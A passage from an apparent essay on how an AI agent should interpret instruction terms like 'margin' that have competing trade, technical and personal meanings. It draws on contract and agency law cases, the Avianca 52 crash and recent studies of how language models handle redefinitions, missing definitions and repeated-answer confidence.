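3. The other side has no reason to know that the outsider means something else.
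4. Nothing in the agreement, or in how the two sides have dealt with each other, displaces the usage.

Frigaliment failed on the first condition and would have struggled with the second, while Gumina failed on the second. Hurst, the horse meat case, involved no outsider.

Courts seldom find the second condition satisfied for someone outside the trade, according to Farnsworth. The court in *Booth Bros. & H. I. Granite Co. v. Baird* said that some usages are so general that nobody can claim ignorance of them, but that ignorance can be an excuse when a usage is confined to one place or trade.

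A regular supplier to a trade has less excuse for not knowing its usage. In a case with an opinion by Hoffman, the paving contractor Nanakuli bought its asphalt from Shell. Pavers in Hawaii expected suppliers to give price protection, which meant holding the old price for work the pavers had already taken on. Shell raised its price from $44 to $76 a ton without giving Nanakuli that protection. Shell did not pave roads, but the court treated the usage as part of the trade in which Shell dealt and restored a jury's award of $220,800.

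The shopkeeper is harder to classify. She is an outsider to accounting but not to retailing, so the relevant usage is that of retailers. If nearly all of them calculate margin on the selling price, she has good reason to know it. But people who teach pricing warn shopkeepers specifically about confusing margin with markup. The more common that confusion is, the weaker the usage becomes, and the less reason anyone has to expect a shopkeeper to use "margin" as accountants do.

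### Two groups of experts and one word

Sometimes both sides are experts, and each follows the usage of its own group. Gurfein recounts a dispute from 1832 about the insurance of a "coppered ship". The shipowner's home port was New York, and the underwriters worked in Boston, where the term meant something different. Justice Story told the jury that there was no contract if neither side had reason to know how the other understood the term. The underwriters won, but the Supreme Court reversed the judgment two years later, reasoning that underwriters should know their clients' usages because that is part of their business.

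This is a sensible way to divide the work when one side exists to serve the other. The client may deal with an underwriter once a year, while the underwriter deals with clients all the time. For the same reason, an agent should be the one to learn its principal's vocabulary.

Lives can also depend on how one group understands another group's word. On the evening of 25 January 1990, Avianca flight 52, a Boeing 707 from Colombia, was waiting to land at Kennedy Airport in New York. Controllers had held it three times, for 77 minutes in all. When they told the crew to expect a further delay, the first officer said he thought they needed "priority". He added that they could hold for about five minutes and no longer had enough fuel to reach Boston, their alternate airport. A controller told the next control unit about the five minutes but not about Boston.

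The crew missed their first approach in bad weather. The captain then told the first officer to tell the controllers that they had an emergency. The first officer radioed that they would try again and were running out of fuel, but did not use the word "emergency". When the captain asked whether he had told the controllers, he said he had. The engines stopped soon afterwards, and the aircraft crashed on Long Island, killing 73 of the 158 people on board.

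The US National Transportation Safety Board's 1991 accident report described how differently pilots and controllers understood "priority". Avianca staff testified that Boeing documents and training had given them the impression that "priority" and "emergency" meant the same to controllers. Controllers testified that they would do their best for a pilot who asked for priority, but that the word did not require any specific response; a pilot who needed emergency handling had to say "emergency".

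The board attributed the crash to the crew's failure to manage their fuel and to communicate an emergency before the fuel ran out. Contributing factors included poor management of the traffic into New York and the lack of standard, understandable terms for low fuel. The word "priority" was therefore only part of the cause. The crew had other chances to make their position clear, and a listener in any profession should recognize "running out of fuel" as a warning.

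An agent can learn as much from the exchange inside the cockpit as from the one on the radio. The captain had given the first officer the right word, but when the first officer relayed the message to the controllers, he replaced it with a description he seems to have thought was adequate. An agent that acts between two groups has two separate jobs. It has to understand its principal in her terms, and then express what she means in terms the recipient will act on. Knowing how controllers used "priority" would not reveal what the first officer meant by it, but their usage determined how much help his aircraft would get.

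### What an AI agent's knowledge of a usage shows

A horse meat dealer learns what the trade means by "50 per cent" by buying and selling horse meat, so his knowledge of the usage is also a sign that he shares it. An AI model can know the same usage from its training without ever having belonged to the trade. It may also know what bricklayers mean by "a thousand" and how the Department of Agriculture classifies chickens. Because an AI agent so often knows a trade's usage, or has reason to know it, asking whether it does is little help in deciding whether that usage governs an instruction.

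An agent that knows the accountants' sense of "margin" has evidence that the usage exists, but not that the shopkeeper instructing it follows that usage. Similarly, an interpreter who speaks Spanish and Portuguese still has to listen for which one a client is speaking. The model's own default to the technical sense is not evidence of what the principal means.

Like the Boston underwriters, an agent with wide knowledge should know its client's usage. Suppose a dealer in horse meat scraps tells it to pay the full rate for lots with "minimum 50 per cent protein". If the agent knows that the trade counts 49.6 per cent as 50, but still deducts $5 a ton from a lot that tests at 49.6, it can't use the excuse that she never explained the term.

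Three kinds of evidence would justify presuming the technical sense.

**The principal's occupation.** A trained accountant who asks for a 50 per cent margin should get $80 without spelling out the formula, unless something suggests she means markup. A doctor who asks for a list of patients with a "chronic" cough means persistent coughs, not severe ones. But the task must also fall within the principal's field. If the same doctor asks the agent to price mugs for a hospital gift shop at a 50 per cent margin, her medical training is no reason to think she means "margin" in the accountants' sense. The presumption in favour of the trade meaning should also be weaker for someone new to the trade, as it was for Flower City.

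**The document's audience.** A tender, tax form or franchise agreement often uses words in a technical sense that its intended readers know. Under section 211 of the Restatement, courts interpret a standard form, wherever reasonable, as treating everyone in a similar position alike, whether or not they understand its terms. If the franchisee's contract is a standard form, "50 per cent margin" should mean $80 for every franchisee, including those who don't know accounting and would read it as $60. An agent she asks to comply with the contract should therefore enter $80. This presumption wouldn't apply if she used the same phrase in a message about the staff Christmas raffle.

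**A third party may read the word technically.** Suppose the owner of the independent shop asks her agent to put in a loan application that she sells at a "50 per cent margin". Her books show that goods costing $40 sell for $60. The bank will take "margin" in the accountants' sense. That doesn't change what she meant, but copying her word would give the bank a false figure. The agent should write "a 33 per cent margin" or "a 50 per cent markup" and tell her why it changed the wording.

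Even with this support, the technical sense is only the agent's starting point. Section 203(b) of the Restatement ranks the evidence of what a contract means, with trade usage last, and the same ranking works for an instruction.

| Evidence, strongest first | What it means in contract law | An example from the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Express terms | What the agreement itself states | She writes "50 per cent margin, so $60 on a $40 item" |
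| Course of performance | Repeated conduct under this agreement that the other side accepts | Under a standing instruction, the agent has added half the cost every week, and she has checked the prices without objecting |
| Course of dealing | The same parties' conduct in earlier transactions | She approved cost plus half when she gave the agent similar jobs last year |
| Usage of trade | Regular practice in the place, vocation or trade | Retailers work out margin on the selling price |

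The ranking matters only when the evidence conflicts. Hurst's contract expressly stated 50 per cent, but the court could read that number in light of the usage, so it didn't have to choose between them. A shopkeeper who fails to notice one $80 label has not adopted the accountants' sense of "margin", because the official comment excludes action on a single occasion from course of performance.

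## How language models treat terms with a local meaning

An agent that knows several senses of "margin" still has to act on one of them. It can fail by ignoring the shopkeeper's own definition when her message or files contain it, or by not suspecting that she has one when they don't. In simple tests, some of the newest models hardly ever make the first mistake but still make the second, and they often give the same wrong answer when asked again.

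### Where a default meaning comes from

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a large collection of text. After each batch of predictions, training slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. If most writers who mention a $40 cost and a 50 per cent margin go on to write "$80", these adjustments make "$80" more likely after similar words. The model's default meaning of "margin" is this tendency to continue as most writers would, not a definition that someone entered.

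A prompt can change how a model interprets a term without changing the model's weights. For example, adding "of the page" after "margin" is enough to make the financial sense unlikely. In *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) distinguish what a model learned in training from the information in its prompt, which may contradict what it learned.

Further training on a specialist field changes the default, but not always for the better. Keng and Sun (2026), in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, compared Llama-3.1-8B, a small general model, with a version given extra medical training. Some of the terms they tested were everyday words with a clinical sense, like "tears" for ruptures in a muscle. The two versions did about equally well at choosing a term's definition from five options (76.1 per cent for the general model and 74.1 for the medical one). The medical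 version was worse at deciding whether a word was jargon in its context. It scored 53.1 per cent and the general model scored 58.8, where guessing would give 50.

The two versions also made opposite mistakes. In 368 cases only the medical version was wrong, and in 367 of them it had taken an ordinary term for jargon. In 197 cases only the general model was wrong, and in 196 of them it had missed the jargon. Keng and Sun measured how much each part of the model contributed directly to its answers, and found that the extra training had mostly changed how heavily the model relied on parts that both versions used. They tested one small model with one kind of extra training, but the result suggests that a pricing agent trained on accounting textbooks may become quicker to read "margin" as accountants do, even when a shopkeeper means markup.

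### When the prompt contains the definition

The Inverse Scaling Prize was a public contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. In one winning task, Redefine, the prompt included an instruction to redefine π as 462, a question about the first digit of π, and two possible answers, 4 and 3. People found this easy. In every model series, the smallest model scored above chance and the largest did worse, falling to chance or below in over half of the series. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that larger models relied more on what they had learned in training, and so gave less weight to the prompt.

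That result is now mostly of historical interest. Wu and Xiao gave the same 1,244 questions to models from 2026. GPT-6-astra followed the new definition 99.8 per cent of the time and GPT-5.6-terra 95.0 per cent. Without the redefinition, both used the ordinary meaning in about 98 per cent of cases, so the new definition overrode a strong default. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash followed the new definition only 63.0 per cent of the time, not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. A shopkeeper who changes to a cheaper model may therefore find that the new model does not follow a definition she has already given.

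### When later text conflicts with the definition

In Redefine, the question comes straight after the definition, but in a real conversation pages of other text may follow a definition. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) tested how much a single later sentence can matter.

In one experiment, researchers told the model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to interpret one word as another, then measured how it would complete a sentence. They used 870 ordered pairs drawn from 30 common words. In their example, the model without any instruction gave "mouse" an 18 per cent probability of completing "The cat chased the tiny gray ..." and "letter" almost none. When told to read "letter" as "mouse", it gave "letter" a probability of 59 per cent and "mouse" 2 per cent.

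Goworek and Dubossarsky then added a sentence between the instruction and the test, unconnected to either. The extra sentence made little difference on its own, but could make a large difference after a redefinition.

| Instruction | Sentence in between | Effect on the redefinition |
|---|---|---|
| Read "letter" as "mouse" | "The letter eats crumbs" | Almost none |
| Read "letter" as "mouse" | "The mouse eats crumbs" | Reverses it |
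| Read "mouse" as "letter" | "The letter eats crumbs" | Reverses it |
| Read "mouse" as "letter" | "The mouse eats crumbs" | Weakens it |

The last row most closely resembles a common situation in the shop. The shopkeeper writes "By margin I mean markup" and then pastes in an email from her accountant, who uses "margin" in the usual way. A model that behaved like this one might then be less likely to use her definition, even though she didn't write the email and hasn't changed her mind.

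Goworek and Dubossarsky acknowledge an important weakness in the experiment, which is that the instruction was about how to read a word but the test measured which word the model wrote. Someone who has agreed to read "letter" as "mouse" can still call the animal a mouse without breaking the agreement. Some of the reversals may therefore be changes in how the model writes, not in what it takes the words to mean. The experiment also covered only one fairly small model, which could not reason before answering. Four other wordings of the instruction, tried on 56 pairs, gave a similar pattern.

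### When the definition has a gap

Principals also give incomplete definitions. The shopkeeper might write "By margin I mean my profit as a percentage" and forget to add "of the cost". A model could complete this with "of the selling price" and treat the result as her definition.

Ejaz and colleagues found models doing something similar with software terms. They took correct definitions from the international standard and made false ones by deleting a phrase or replacing key words with related ones, which gave them 4,618 of each. They then asked five models, one of them both with and without reasoning, whether each definition was correct. Most models were better at rejecting the false definitions than at accepting the correct ones, the reverse of what the researchers had expected.

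| Model | Correct definitions accepted | False definitions rejected | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.6% | 63.0% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.8% | 94.4% | 66% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.2% | 96.1% | 65% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 32.9% | 89.6% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.2% | 92.1% | 57% |
| GPT-5.2 without reasoning | 16.3% | 96.2% | 56% |

A model that rejected everything would average 50 per cent, so the high scores in the third column are less impressive than they look. Ejaz and colleagues read samples of the models' explanations and found that most models had often rejected correct definitions for faults that did not exist.

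Every model was worse at detecting a missing phrase than a wrong word. Opus 4.6 detected 83.2 per cent of the replaced words but only 48.4 per cent of the deletions. One definition described standby redundancy as the use of spare elements that stay inoperative until a failure occurs "in a primary element". With the last four words deleted, GPT-5.2 with reasoning still accepted the definition and supplied the missing idea in its explanation. An agent that did this with the shopkeeper's definition would fill the gap with its default, and its note to her would make the result look like her own rule.

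These figures don't show how often models misread instructions, because an engineer may use "failure" correctly and still object to the wording of a standard's definition. The study also used only one standard and one prompt. The prompt printed in the paper has a place for the definition but none for the term. If the models never saw the term, that could explain some of their rejections. Ejaz and colleagues advise users to define important terms explicitly, even standard ones.

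### When the definition is missing

Wu and Xiao's main experiments concern definitions that the model doesn't see. People who draft a contract clause don't repeat definitions from elsewhere in the contract, because they expect readers to know them. But software that searches long documents often gives the model only a few passages. In Wu and Xiao's tests on contracts, those passages included the relevant definition only 29 to 44 per cent of the time.

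The researchers built four sets of multiple-choice questions whose answers depend on a local definition. The first set used made-up vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group. The other three came from commercial contracts, the glossaries of 35 Reddit communities, and the documentation of a decentralised exchange. A language model drafted most of the questions and answers. GPT-5.6-terra, GPT-6-astra and two versions of DeepSeek Flash answered questions with and without a definition, though not every model answered every set.

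On 761 questions about the made-up vocabularies, the original definition raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's accuracy from 69.9 to 96.6 per cent. The gain was smaller on 1,500 questions about real contracts, where GPT-5.6-terra improved from 78.7 to 84.0 per cent. The definitions corrected 163 of its 320 errors but introduced 83 new ones. Some definitions referred to other parts of the contract, and some questions were faulty, but Wu and Xiao could not tell how much each problem contributed. On a separate set of 671 contract questions, the original wording raised accuracy from 77.2 to 98.2 per cent.

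Wu and Xiao decided in advance whether each term in the made-up vocabularies would be a common word with a new meaning, an invented word, or a word in its usual sense. These are the error rates on the 456 questions both models answered, when the models were given no definition.

| Type of term | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GPT-6-astra |
|---|---|---|
| Common word with a new meaning | 44.2% | 36.5% |
| Invented word | 25.3% | 12.7% |
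| Word in its usual sense | 14.8% | 4.2% |

The common words caused the most trouble, even though the invented words were much rarer. DeepSeek's error rate for redefined common words was lower on the full set of 761 questions, at 36 per cent, but still the highest of the three.

An unfamiliar word gives the model a reason to stop, which a familiar word like "margin" would not. *X-SYNTH* (2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6 handled an email with the subject "Create FZ for PO". It flagged both abbreviations as unknown and considered whether FZ was a document, a system or a step in a process. It then wrongly concluded that there was nothing to file, but anyone who read its reasoning could see what it was missing.

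It may seem unfair to call all of these answers errors, since a model that has only one clause of a contract may be reasonable to read "Trademarks" in its usual sense. The answer is wrong only when judged against the whole contract. Wu and Xiao accept that a reader may have no way to infer a special meaning from a passage that gives no hint of one. For an agent, whether such an answer counts as an error matters less than whether anything in its own answers shows that a definition is missing.

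### Errors that survive a vote

Wu and Xiao tried checking DeepSeek V4 Flash's answers to the 761 questions by asking again and taking a vote. The answer to which the model first gave the highest probability was wrong for 229 questions. They then drew ten more answers to each question, with some randomness in the choice of words.

For 93 of the 229 errors (41 per cent), all ten new answers repeated the same mistake. A majority vote left 142 errors (62 per cent) in place and corrected the rest. Voting helped less where the default was most misleading. It left 65 per cent of the errors on redefined common words, compared with 43 per cent of those on words in their usual sense, although the second figure is based on only 21 errors.

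Disagreement among the ten answers was also a poor warning sign. Suppose we pick one wrong answer and one right answer at random and guess that the one with more disagreement is wrong. For redefined common words, we would be right about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. If we instead guessed that the answer with lower stated confidence was wrong, we would do slightly worse than chance, at 46 per cent. For invented words, disagreement would give the right guess 64 per cent of the time and stated confidence 72 per cent.

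Asking DeepSeek V4 Flash to define the term first, without seeing the source, did not help much. Its accuracy was 70.8 per cent with its own definition and 69.9 per cent without any. Writing the definition first corrected 86 errors but introduced 79. An agent that starts by writing down what "margin" means may only be writing down the meaning it would have assumed anyway.

Wu and Xiao ran the voting test on only one model, with made-up vocabularies, so their results don't show whether GPT-6-astra repeats its errors as consistently. The quality of the questions also varied. When two models checked 20 questions from each set against the sources, both supported the stored answer on 18 of the made-up questions and 13 of the contract questions, but on only three from Reddit and five from the exchange. Wu and Xiao therefore treat the Reddit and exchange sets as exploratory. All the questions offered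 four options, and the models being tested could not search the source, ask what a term meant or decline to answer. Most importantly, Wu and Xiao designed the questions to test the limits of definitions, so the error rates don't measure how often live requests go wrong.

### What agreement among an agent's answers is worth

Developers often measure a model's confidence by asking it the same question several times and checking how closely the answers agree. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this method and warns that a model can be consistent and wrong.

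In the margin case, the agent can't learn what the shopkeeper meant by checking whether its own answers agree. Suppose it works out the price ten times and gets $80 every time. Those answers depend only on the model and its input. If the input would be the same whether the shopkeeper meant markup or the accountants' margin, ten answers of $80 are equally likely either way. If the odds were 7 to 3 in favour of $80 before the test, they stay at 7 to 3 however many times the agent gets that answer.

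Repeated answers could still reveal the agent's doubt if they varied in proportion to it. A model that chose $80 seven times in ten would choose it ten times in a row less than 3 per cent of the time. But a model that always picks the more likely sense will give the same answer every time, whether the odds are 7 to 3 or 700 to 3.

Other measures of uncertainty also work less well when questions are ambiguous. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, tested 16 of them on five models. They wrote 539 clear questions and made a vague version of each by removing details, so that nobody could answer it without asking for clarification. They scored each measure on how well it picked out the bad answers, with 0 for random choice and 1 for a perfect ranking. Every measure did worse on the clear and vague questions together than on the clear ones alone. Semantic entropy,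 which groups repeated answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread, fell from 0.589 to 0.444, and a measure of stated confidence fell from 0.611 to 0.422. Most of the vague questions were unclear about who or what they referred to, so the study doesn't show how the measures would handle a word with two precise senses.

Disagreement among answers, however, can be informative. In *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025), a second model read the varying answers and judged whether an ambiguous question was the cause. When it identified ambiguity as the cause, clarifying the question greatly reduced the uncertainty. So if an agent gets $60 three times out of ten, it has good reason to look further or ask the shopkeeper, though getting $80 all ten times isn't good reason to skip those checks.

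An agent can also vary the question instead of repeating it. *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026) describes methods that generate several clarifications or altered versions of an input and measure how much the answers change. These methods could help in the shop if one version mentioned markup. But *Detect Before You Disambiguate* (2026) warns that paraphrases and suggested clarifications may already be based on one interpretation. If the agent rewords the instruction as "a profit of half the selling price", every answer will be $80, because the rewording has removed the ambiguity it was meant to reveal.

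A second model may not provide an independent opinion either. On the questions about made-up vocabularies, DeepSeek V4 Flash also missed 78 per cent of the questions that GPT-6-astra missed. If their errors had been unrelated, the figure would have been about 29 per cent. Some of this overlap may come from questions that are difficult for other reasons, but two models could easily both answer $80 because they learned "margin" from similar text.

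A model's confidence is a better guide to whether its answer is right when the model has the missing definition. Wu and Xiao also tested Jev, a model that reports its own confidence. On the made-up vocabularies, the chance that it was less confident in a wrong answer than in a right one rose from 64 to 82 per cent when it had a definition drafted from the source. The agent should therefore look for how the shopkeeper uses "margin" before relying on its confidence in the price.

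## Notice that the principal may mean something else

An agent may have seen enough to suspect that the shopkeeper uses "margin" in her own way, even if it doesn't know what she means by it. Lawyers call this having notice. Under Section 2.02, the context in which a reasonable agent reads an instruction includes any circumstances the agent has notice of.

### The grades of notice

Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a person has notice of a fact if she knows it, has reason to know it, has received an effective notification of it, or should know it to fulfil a duty she owes to someone else. Section 1.04 gives this definition and section 5.01 repeats it. The Colorado Supreme Court quotes it in full in *Rocky Mountain Exploration, Inc. v. Davis Graham & Stubbs LLP* (2018).

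DeMott (2003), in *When Is a Principal Charged with an Agent's Knowledge?*, explains the grades with the example of Dora, an estate agent selling a property for Henry. Dora notices small piles of sawdust around the foundations of a building and knows that sawdust is a sign of termites, but she looks no further because she doesn't want to delay the sale. She doesn't know that the building has termites, but she has reason to know that it very probably does. If she had never visited the property, she would have no reason to know. But if her duty to Henry included an inspection, she should know about the termites.

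"Reason to know" therefore concerns the conclusions a person should draw from facts she already has. The Maine Legislature's *Knowledge and notice* (2005), a statute with a similar definition, limits "reason to know" to the facts the person knew at the time. "Should know" can require her to gather more facts.

The shopkeeper's agent knows her meaning if she has explained it. It has reason to know if it has opened last year's price list and the prices fit only markup, even if it never worked out the percentages. It should know if the price list was in the folder she gave it for this job, even if it never opened the list. She gives it notification if she emails its inbox about how she will use "margin" from now on. Under the Maine statute, a person gives notification by taking reasonable steps to inform the other person, so an agent that skipped the email could not use that as an excuse.

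English marine insurance cases use the phrase "blind-eye knowledge" when someone suspects bad news and avoids confirming it. One judgment refers to Nelson at the battle of Copenhagen, who put his telescope to his blind eye to avoid seeing what he knew was there. An agent does much the same when it sees a file called "How we price" and leaves it unopened to finish sooner.

A reader can have notice that a word has a special meaning without having notice of what that meaning is. In the Colorado case, a company called RMEI sold oil and gas interests to Lario, which was secretly acting for Tracker, a company RMEI had fallen out with. The sale documents mentioned that Lario "has other investors or partners". RMEI argued that this meant only that Lario might pass on a share later. The Colorado Supreme Court disagreed, with two justices dissenting, and held that RMEI had notice that Lario was acting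 for others, though not of who they were. The court added that a seller who cares about this can ask. Similarly, an agent that finds a note in the shop's folder saying "margins worked out our usual way" would know that the shop has its own method, but not what the method is.

### When an ambiguous instruction protects the agent

Section 44 of the Restatement (Second) of Agency (1958) covers ambiguous instructions. If the ambiguity comes from facts the agent has no notice of, the agent may act on what it reasonably believes the principal intends, even if that belief is wrong. Under comment c, however, an agent that "should realize the possibility of conflicting interpretations" when it acts ordinarily has no authority to go ahead and must get clearer instructions. The word "ordinarily" leaves room for cases in which the agent cannot ask.

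Comment c requires only that a second interpretation be possible, even if the agent thinks it less likely. Suppose an agent correctly puts the odds at 7 to 3 in favour of $80. Then $80 is the best available guess, but the agent still has notice that it may be wrong.

The test also covers what the agent *should* realise. A model that answers $80 ten times out of ten may never have considered that the principal might mean markup, but this excuses it only if nothing it had seen should have made it consider that.

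### An order to buy "when the market opened"

On 19 July 1972, David Leahy asked Leonard Betz, a representative of the stockbrokers R. Rowland & Company, to buy him 1,000 shares of Occidental Petroleum. Trading in the stock was suspended. Leahy testified that he told Betz to buy the next morning, after the market had opened and resumed trading, and to phone him immediately to confirm. Betz remembered being told to buy when the market opened. The Supreme Court of Missouri, in *R. Rowland & Co. v. Leahy* (1978), saw no material difference between the two accounts.

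Betz could have carried out the instruction in two ways. If he placed the order during the suspension, a specialist at the exchange would match it with other waiting orders, and Leahy would pay a "pool" price when trading resumed. If Betz waited until trading resumed, Leahy would pay the price set by competitive bids.

Betz placed one order that day and another at 9:18 the next morning. Trading resumed at about 10:30, and shortly afterwards a secretary at the firm phoned Leahy to say she had his shares at the pool price of $18¼. The stock was then selling for $16. Leahy refused to pay. On 7 August the firm sold the shares for $13¼ and sued him for the loss of $5 a share, or $5,000 in all, excluding any fees.

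The firm lost at trial and on appeal. The Supreme Court of Missouri quoted section 44 and comment c, and held that Betz should have realised that the instruction could be taken in two ways. By acting without asking, he took the risk of being wrong, so his firm had to bear the loss. The court didn't need to decide whether Leahy's interpretation was the better one, because Betz had no authority to choose between two interpretations he should have noticed.

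Of the $5,000 the firm paid, the misunderstanding accounts for $2,250, the gap between 18¼ and 16. The other $2,750 came from the later fall to 13¼, a loss Leahy would have borne himself if Betz had bought at 16 and Leahy had kept the shares until August. Some courts divide such losses. According to a judgment quoted in Alexi's *Is there a duty upon a stockbroker to ensure that the instructions*, a Canadian judge apportioned liability, holding that a broker must make sure instructions are "crystal clear" but that the customer has a parallel duty to give clear ones.

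The opinion in Leahy's case mentions no earlier dealings between the two men and nothing unusual in how Leahy spoke. The doubt came from the wording of the order combined with the exchange's handling of suspended stocks, which a broker would know better than most customers. "When the market opened" could mean the start of the day's business or the return of trading in this stock, and only someone who knew about pool prices would see that the difference could cost money. An agent's professional knowledge can help give it notice, even if it knows nothing special about the principal.

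### An instruction that became ambiguous later

William Gardenhire and his former wife sold land in Arizona for $18,000. The buyers paid $5,000 at once and owed the rest in instalments of at least $200 a month. Gardenhire wrote to Phoenix Title, the company handling the payments, and told it to pay his share of "each of the monthly payments of $200.00" to his former wife, to support their three children. In 1963 the buyers paid off the remaining $9,749.31 in a single payment, and the company passed the money to her without asking him. A year later he learned that the children were in foster homes.

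The Arizona Court of Appeals, in *Gardenhire v. Phoenix Title and Trust Co* (1970), held that the company should have contacted him first. His letter described the money as child support, which people normally pay monthly. The letter also allowed that he might never receive anything from the sale, and the contract let the buyers pay early. Once they did, the terms did not show whether he wanted his former wife to have the whole sum or only the monthly amounts.

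The company had followed the letter for about a year without difficulty, because the monthly payments gave it no reason to choose between the two interpretations. The same can happen in the shop if the shopkeeper has only ever asked for 10 per cent margins, because rounding hides the difference between the two senses. When she first asks for 50 per cent, the agent can't treat her silence about the earlier prices as approval of either formula.

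### Ranking the signs of a different meaning

An AI agent can use the grades of notice to check what it has seen and what it could easily see. The table ranks five kinds of evidence that the shopkeeper means markup, strongest first.

| Evidence | Example | Grade of notice |
|---|---|---|
| A definition in the conversation | "By margin I mean what I add to the cost" | Knowledge |
| A glossary in files the agent can open | The shop's handbook defines margin as a percentage of cost | Knowledge once the agent has read it; before that, "should know" if the job calls for reading it |
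| The principal's past usage | An old sheet labels an item bought at $30 and sold at $45 as "50 per cent margin" | Reason to know |
| Figures that fit only one reading | She expects $12,000 from selling 200 of the $40 items | Reason to know, if nothing else explains the figures |
| General knowledge | Shopkeepers often confuse margin with markup | Open to argument |

A definition in the conversation comes first because the principal wrote it herself, for this agent, and probably recently. A glossary is just as explicit, but someone else may have written it, and she may never have read it.

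The old sheet is strong evidence because it pairs the disputed word with her formula, cost plus half. In the accountants' sense, the $30 item would have sold for $60. A single row could be a typing error or a sale price, but ten rows with different costs and the same ratio would be hard to explain any other way. Courts use this kind of evidence too. In a dispute between brokers and a customer over cotton futures, the U.S. Supreme Court interpreted the customer's telegraphed "stop" order as the parties had understood such orders, to mean a sale at the stated prices or, failing that, at the next best price.

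Her forecast of $12,000 fits a price of $60 on 200 items, but she might also mean $80 and expect to sell only 150 of them. Figures like this rank below past usage as evidence because they don't contain the word "margin" and often have several explanations.

Sometimes, however, the figure alone shows which meaning is intended. Profit on an item that cost money is always less than its selling price, so a margin in the accountants' sense is always below 100 per cent. If the shopkeeper asks for a "120 per cent margin", she can only mean markup, and an item that cost her $40 should be priced at $88. If she asks for a "50 per cent margin" the next day, the earlier request is good evidence of what she means, and better than a handbook she may not have read.

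### Whether general knowledge counts as notice

Training has given most models the information that people confuse margin with markup. On one view, this alone gives an agent reason to consider that a shopkeeper who writes "margin" may mean markup.

The legal definition gives this view some support, because it counts what Dora learned from her training or experience, such as what sawdust means. In another of DeMott's examples, Dora lives in the neighbourhood of Henry's property and knows that high winds damage buildings there. She therefore has reason to know that his property is at risk, although she has seen no damage to it.

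It also doesn't seem to matter that the model learned about the confusion long before it met this shopkeeper. In an English case of 1884, a company secretary learned at a relative's funeral that someone had a claim on some of the company's shares. The court held that the company did not have notice of the claim, because he wasn't there on company business. American courts mostly ask whether the knowledge matters to the agent's duties. A comment in the Second Restatement reads, "the mind of the agent cannot be divided into compartments". These cases are about when a principal is answerable for what an agent knows, which is a different question, but it would be odd for an agent to ignore relevant knowledge only because it came from somewhere else.

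A chance below one half that the principal means something else can also be enough. O'Gorman (2014), in *Contract Law and the Hand Formula*, points out that under the Restatement of Contracts a person may have reason to know something that is probably false, as long as there is a substantial chance that it is true.

The objection is that almost every technical word has some history of misuse. In a pricing instruction, "cost", "net", "stock" and "discount" could each have a private meaning. If an instruction contains ten such words, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of meaning something unusual, the chance that at least one does is about 40 per cent. If general knowledge always counted as notice, under comment c the agent would lose its authority to carry out nearly any instruction until it had queried every technical word. A principal who used the words correctly would face the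 same questions as one who didn't, and would soon answer them without reading them.

Dora's sawdust example suggests what counts as notice. Everyone in her profession knows that houses can have termites, but nobody thinks this gives an estate agent notice about every house she sells. Dora has notice because she saw sawdust at this one. The winds are a harder example because she saw nothing there, but they blow through one small neighbourhood and threaten any building in it. "Laypeople misuse technical terms" is like the general fact about termites, while "Independent shopkeepers often say 'margin' when they set prices by markup" is closer to the winds, though it is true of only some shopkeepers.

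So general knowledge should count when it concerns a particular confusion that is common among people like the principal, and when both senses would work in the task but give materially different results. A bare "50 per cent margin" from an independent shopkeeper qualifies. The same words from a trained accountant pricing her own stock do not, and neither does "discount" if the agent knows of no other sense that shopkeepers use. Even when it counts, general knowledge only gives the agent a reason to doubt $80, and the agent would need to know more about this shopkeeper to treat $60 as her known meaning.

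An agent with such a doubt should search first. It can check a price list without taking up the shopkeeper's time with a question.

### When an operator's glossary and the user's own usage conflict

An AI agent's operator and its user may define the same word differently. Suppose a software firm, the operator, sells a pricing assistant to shops, and its hidden instructions include a glossary that defines "margin" as accountants do, as profit divided by selling price. A shopkeeper's old price sheet lists an item that cost her $30 at $45 under "50 per cent margin", which suggests she means profit divided by cost. If she now asks for a 50 per cent margin on an item that cost her $40, the price would be $80 by the glossary's definition and $60 by the one on her sheet.

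The glossary, like the "Margin %" field in the till system, shows what the software's maker means by "margin", and she has probably never seen the glossary. The sheet shows what she means, so the agent should read her instruction as a price of $60. The agent still needs the glossary when it reports back. Telling her that the new price gives "a 33 per cent margin" would be correct by the maker's definition but would confuse her, so the agent should state the price and the formula.

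The glossary has more weight if she has had reason to adopt it. For example, the assistant might show the definition beside the box she types in, or she might have taken a course on the product after she made the sheet. Her old habit and the new definition are then both plausible guides to what she means today, so the agent has notice of two readings, and under comment c it should ask.

Sometimes the operator is also the user's employer. Suppose the user manages one branch of a chain, and head office supplies the agent and sets a rule that no item may sell below "a 40 per cent margin". The chain is now the principal. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) includes a duty to follow lawful instructions from the principal and from "persons designated by the principal", and a branch manager would normally be one of them. Head office uses "margin" in the accountants'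 sense, so an item that costs $40 must sell for at least $66.67. The manager uses it to mean markup, so she is asking for $60.

The agent can't follow both instructions, but it should still read each one in its author's sense, recognize that the manager's price breaks the rule, and tell her what the minimum is. It should not assume she meant $80 just because that price complies.

An operator could also instruct the agent to treat every "margin" as profit over selling price, whatever the user means by it. Under OpenAI's chain of command, the developer's instruction would take priority and the agent might be unable to enter $60, although that is still what the shopkeeper asked for. The Restatement has no rule for whose vocabulary takes priority when several principals share an agent. It requires an agent acting for both sides of a deal to treat each in good faith and disclose facts that would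 affect their judgement. That duty doesn't strictly apply here, because pricing a shelf isn't a deal between the shopkeeper and the software firm, but the reasoning behind it still applies because she can't protect herself from a definition she doesn't know about. The agent should tell her about the definition before it enters $80, so that she can ask for "a 50 per cent markup" or set the price by hand.

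### How far the agent has to search

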